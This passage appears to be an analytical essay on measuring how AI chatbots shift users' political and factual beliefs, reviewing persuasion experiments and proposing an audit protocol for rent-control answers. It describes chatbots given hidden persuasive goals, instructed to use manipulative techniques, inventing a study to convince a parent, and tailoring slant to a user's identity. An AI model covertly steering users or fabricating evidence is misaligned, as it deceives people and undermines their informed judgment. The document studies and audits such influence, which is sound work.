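The four conditions form a *procedural standard* for judging influence, based on how the influence works. A *directional standard* is based on whether people's views move closer to a given target, such as the truth, the political centre, or the opinions people reach in deliberative polls. The benchmark by Hewitt and colleagues uses deliberative polls.

The two standards can conflict. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone using good arguments to persuade a person to give a child a nutritious meal. The person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient, so a sound procedure leads to a bad outcome. In the opposite case, a chatbot invents a study to convince a worried parent that a vaccine is safe. The parent believes something true because of a made-up study, and may start to doubt the real studies if they discover the lie.

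On factual questions, a useful check is whether an answer moves users' beliefs toward the truth. If users know less about the cause of global warming after reading an answer, something is wrong with it, however careful the procedure behind it looked. Questions of value have no correct direction, so whoever decides which way to move users' beliefs is making a political choice for them.

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on procedure partly because people agree more about which methods are wrong than about which outcomes are. But the methods used in a text don't reliably predict its effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to steer them on public policy, finance or health. In one condition it was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques,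 and in another it had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. How often the model used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour.

This means someone has to examine both the text of an answer and its readers. A developer can't certify an answer as harmless just by counting manipulative phrases, or assume that an influential answer is manipulative.

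### A weak opponent

A chatbot might defend a rent cap by writing, "Some opponents think that tenants have no right to complain about their rent, but everyone needs a home." Some opponents probably think that, and the rebuttal is easy to examine. But the answer fails on fair selection because it leaves out the serious objection that landlords may build less. It might also make users more resistant to that objection when they meet it later, as inoculation can.

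Rebutting a weak argument can be fair. The claim that vaccines cause autism is weak, but many parents have heard it, so an answer that leaves it out is less useful to them. The answer should make clear whether it is addressing the most common argument or the best one. A developer could test a chatbot's answer on rent control by asking informed opponents of the policy for their three best arguments, then checking whether the answer addresses any of them.

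### True claims from one side

Suppose there are ten equally good studies of whether rent caps reduce evictions. Six find that they do and four find that they don't. Each study doubles the odds of its own conclusion, and a reader starts out 50% sure. Here is what a perfectly logical reader would believe after four different answers, if they took the studies in the answer to be all there is:

| Studies the answer describes | Belief that caps reduce evictions |
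|---|---|
| All ten | 80% |
| The six favourable ones | 98% |
| One on each side | 50% |
| Three favourable, two unfavourable | 67% |

With all ten studies, the odds are $2^6 / 2^4 = 4$ to 1, or 80%. The six favourable studies alone give odds of 64 to 1. Every answer in the table is true, but only the one with all ten studies leads the reader to odds of 4 to 1. The answer in the last row keeps the right proportions but still understates the case, because it includes only one more favourable study than unfavourable ones, instead of two. A weighted answer could avoid this by reporting that six of ten equally good studies found fewer evictions, without describing each one.

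The one-sided answer misleads only a reader who doesn't know how the chatbot chose the studies. A reader who learns that there are ten studies, and that the chatbot described only the favourable ones, can work out that the other four found no reduction and return to 80%.

### One contrary result near the top

Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants looked up candidates on a search engine, and some saw rankings that put pages favouring one candidate at the top. These rankings could shift preferences by 20% or more, for example by raising that candidate's support from 50 people in 100 to 60.

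In some versions, Epstein and Robertson put one page favouring the other candidate near the top. This could hide the bias so well that participants showed no awareness of it, but the ranking still shifted their preferences.

Adding an opposing view made the selection here fairer by a simple count, as it normally does, but it also removed the clue that might have made users suspicious. One opposing paragraph in a slanted AI answer might do the same.

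We don't know how well this carries over to chatbots. Search engine users choose which pages to open and may never read an opposing one, whereas an AI answer shows them the opposing paragraph. Reading it could offset part of the slant.

### A chatbot that aims for the middle

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, gave GPT-4o the goal of moving people to the midpoint of a seven-point scale. In his first experiment, 811 Americans could talk to a chatbot for six minutes about US support for Ukraine. The midpoint was keeping support at its current level. Walter gave the persuasive chatbot each person's initial opinion and fact-checked arguments for drawing people to the middle from either side. He instructed the control chatbot to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion.

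The persuasive chatbot reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points compared with the control, and the effect was still statistically significant about a month later. The control chatbot was meant to keep people's opinions where they were, so some of that difference may come from it stopping the control group from drifting towards the middle.

The second experiment, on immigration, had 838 people in its main comparison. Some talked to the chatbot, some to a human persuader who could earn a $1 bonus, and some read a plain text. Polarization fell by about 10 percentage points in all three groups, with no significant differences between them. The drop was measured against people's own earlier answers, and there was no untreated group. Walter had also excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so regression to the mean would have moved the others towards it anyway.

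The text contained the same arguments for both sides that the human persuaders had, so it resembles a multi-perspective answer. Judging by this experiment, it did about as well as a chatbot with a hidden target.

Walter's chatbot did well on truth and gave people reasons they could examine. It did badly on fair selection because it chose reasons based on what the user believed rather than on the evidence. A strong supporter of Ukraine heard reasons for less support, and a strong opponent heard reasons for more. It also did badly on openness because users didn't know it had a target.

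By a directional standard, the experiment succeeded only if the midpoint was the right target. Walter calls the midpoint a debatable design choice in an earlier version of the paper. It was current policy, so if the government had doubled its support, the "unpolarized" opinion would have changed without any new evidence. A midpoint is clearly the wrong target when the answer to a question is known, since users shouldn't end up half-believing, for example, that humans cause global warming.

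The chatbot could have met the openness condition by announcing its target at the start. That would probably have weakened its effect, but the next experiment shows that open persuasion can still work well.

### How far a hidden slant moves people

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

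| | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

On a 0-to-10 scale with a standard deviation of 2.5, the hidden persuasion moved people by less than 0.1 points and the open conversation moved them by 0.9 points, or 0.36 standard deviations. If the three groups were the same size, and ratings before and after correlated at 0.8, the margin of error on the hidden effect would be about ±0.05 standard deviations. The hidden effect could then be zero, but it couldn't plausibly be close to the open conversation's effect.

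This is the best evidence so far on hidden persuasion in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that a slanted answer is harmless to someone who asks about the policy directly. The chatbot argued only when the topic arose, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot often. Kalla concludes that chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations, so experiments that assign people to them probably overstate the danger to democracy. But a user who asks whether the city should cap rents has chosen to discuss the policy.

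A study in *PNAS Nexus* by Shu, Karell and colleagues comes closer to that situation. According to *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two little-known events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia entries, and others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request or instructions to take a liberal or conservative slant. GPT-4o's summaries were all factually accurate but differed in framing, tone and emphasis.

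The researchers then asked for opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and scored them from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Participants averaged 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading GPT-4o's neutral summaries, a difference of 2.5% of the scale's length. The researchers attribute the difference to a liberal bias in the model, but Wikipedia entries are also framed in a particular way, so the comparison can't show which text was closer to neutral.

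The deliberately liberal summaries moved readers of all political leanings in a liberal direction, while the conservative ones mainly moved people who already leaned conservative. If that result holds, a conservative slant could widen the gap between readers even when everyone gets the same text. Karell suspects that the effects would have disappeared for famous events, because people already have firm views about them.

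### Small effects on many people

A shift of one percentage point hardly matters to any individual but might matter in a vote. Suppose that all the popular chatbots lean the same way on a referendum and raise support by one point among the people who ask about it. Estimates of how many US adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%. If 8% of voters ask about the referendum, total support rises by 0.08 points, and if 40% ask, it rises by 0.4 points. Even the larger shift would reverse only a very close result, such as 50.3% to 49.7%.

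The shifts add up only if they go in the same direction, as they would if an AI favoured the same side with every user. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents would largely have cancelled out in a vote.

Effects could also build up within one person. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* argues that small nudges, such as selecting facts and emphasizing certain perspectives, can compound into significant influence. Kalla found little sign of this after eight weeks, possibly because exposure was sparse. Karell thinks the effects of AI summaries might accumulate over many uses, but nobody has shown that they do.

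In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for large effects in the 2026 midterms and found none. Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated ads, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. In one campaign, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbots. Tadepalli argues that persuasion experiments are misleading because participants have already agreed to pay attention.

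His evidence counts against dramatic effects but can't rule out small ones, because nobody could detect a 0.4-point shift within a four-point polling error. Limited attention is also less of an obstacle for multi-perspective answers than for campaign messages, because the user wants an answer.

Under a procedural standard, a hidden slant is wrong even if it changes nobody's beliefs, but its size still matters for deciding how much effort to spend looking for it. On present evidence, an undisclosed slant in ordinary conversations deserves less effort than one that affects every answer to a question people ask before voting.

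### What each format does and how someone could abuse it

In this table, *direct* means an experiment tested AI answers in roughly that format. *Transfer* means the evidence comes from research on messages or media made by people. *Conjecture* means an inference that nobody has tested.

| Format | Attitudes | Polarization | Trust | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without a verdict | Little average change if both cases are equally strong, otherwise a pull towards the stronger one (transfer) | Probably little change, though each side may prefer its own paragraph (transfer) | Much higher than after an answer that opposes the user, slightly lower than after one that agrees (direct) | Putting a strong case beside a weak one under equal headings (conjecture), or giving a false view equal standing (transfer) |
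| Answer with a rebuttal | Slightly more movement towards the conclusion than after a one-sided answer (direct, one experiment, and transfer) | Both sides usually move in the same direction, and backfire is rare (transfer) | Somewhat higher credibility than a one-sided answer (transfer) | Rebutting only a weak opponent, or protecting a false conclusion against later evidence (conjecture) |
| Weighted answer | A clear rise in perceived expert agreement and a small rise in belief (transfer) | A smaller gap if both sides accept the weights (conjecture) | Higher if users think the weights are fair, lower if they suspect bias (conjecture) | Choosing friendly experts or an outdated survey (conjecture) |
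| Staged debate | Small shifts, similar to those from a two-column list (direct, 39 people) | Possibly a wider gap if the personas have party labels and attack each other (conjecture) | Unknown | Giving one persona better arguments or the last word (conjecture) |

The trust results for answers without a verdict are the strongest direct evidence in the table. But they concern questions of value, so they don't support giving such answers to factual questions like those about global warming.

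### A test for auditors

An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot informs people about rent control could run the following test:

1. Collect answers with scripted users of different political identities, and have them push back over several messages. Answers can depend on the user's stated identity, as Timoneda found with 7,500 such conversations, and an individual user has no way of seeing this.
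2. Randomly assign readers to one of three texts: the chatbot's answer, a longer briefing that informed people on both sides accept as fair, or something unrelated to housing.
3. Measure support for a rent cap before and after reading. Compare both the average and the standard deviation with those of the group that read the unrelated text.
4. Test knowledge of the main facts and of each side's best arguments, including any that the chatbot left out.
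5. Ask for opinions again about a month later, in a survey that looks unrelated, as Walter did. This makes people less likely to give the answers they think the researchers want.
6. Give the chatbot's answer to a separate group, then show them the strongest arguments it omitted and explain how the developer composed it. Record whether their opinions move and whether they object.

The unrelated text is essential for measuring how far the information itself moves people. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group information cards that also favoured one option, which is a good way to measure what a conversation adds to static information, but not the effect of the information itself.

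If the answer informs readers, they should learn more about both sides' arguments, and their average opinion should end up close to that of people who read the briefing. Seeing the omitted arguments should then change that average little. If readers' opinion moves towards one side while they learn only that side's arguments, and moves back once they see the rest, the answer has misled them.

A wider spread of opinion is harder to interpret, because it may mean that people who had never thought about rent control are forming a view. A wider spread is a warning sign if it grows more than it does among readers of the briefing, or if it grows while knowledge stays the same.

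If each group has 600 people and their before and after ratings correlate at 0.8, the auditor would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.1 standard deviations or a 10% rise in the spread. Detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, as in Kalla's experiment, would take about 4,900 people per group.

About 70% of Walter's participants took part in his follow-up, so the auditor would have to recruit roughly 860 people per group to have 600 left for the follow-up. Effects also fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained after a month. At that rate, an initial shift of 0.25 standard deviations would shrink to about 0.1, the smallest shift that a study with 600 people per group could reliably detect.
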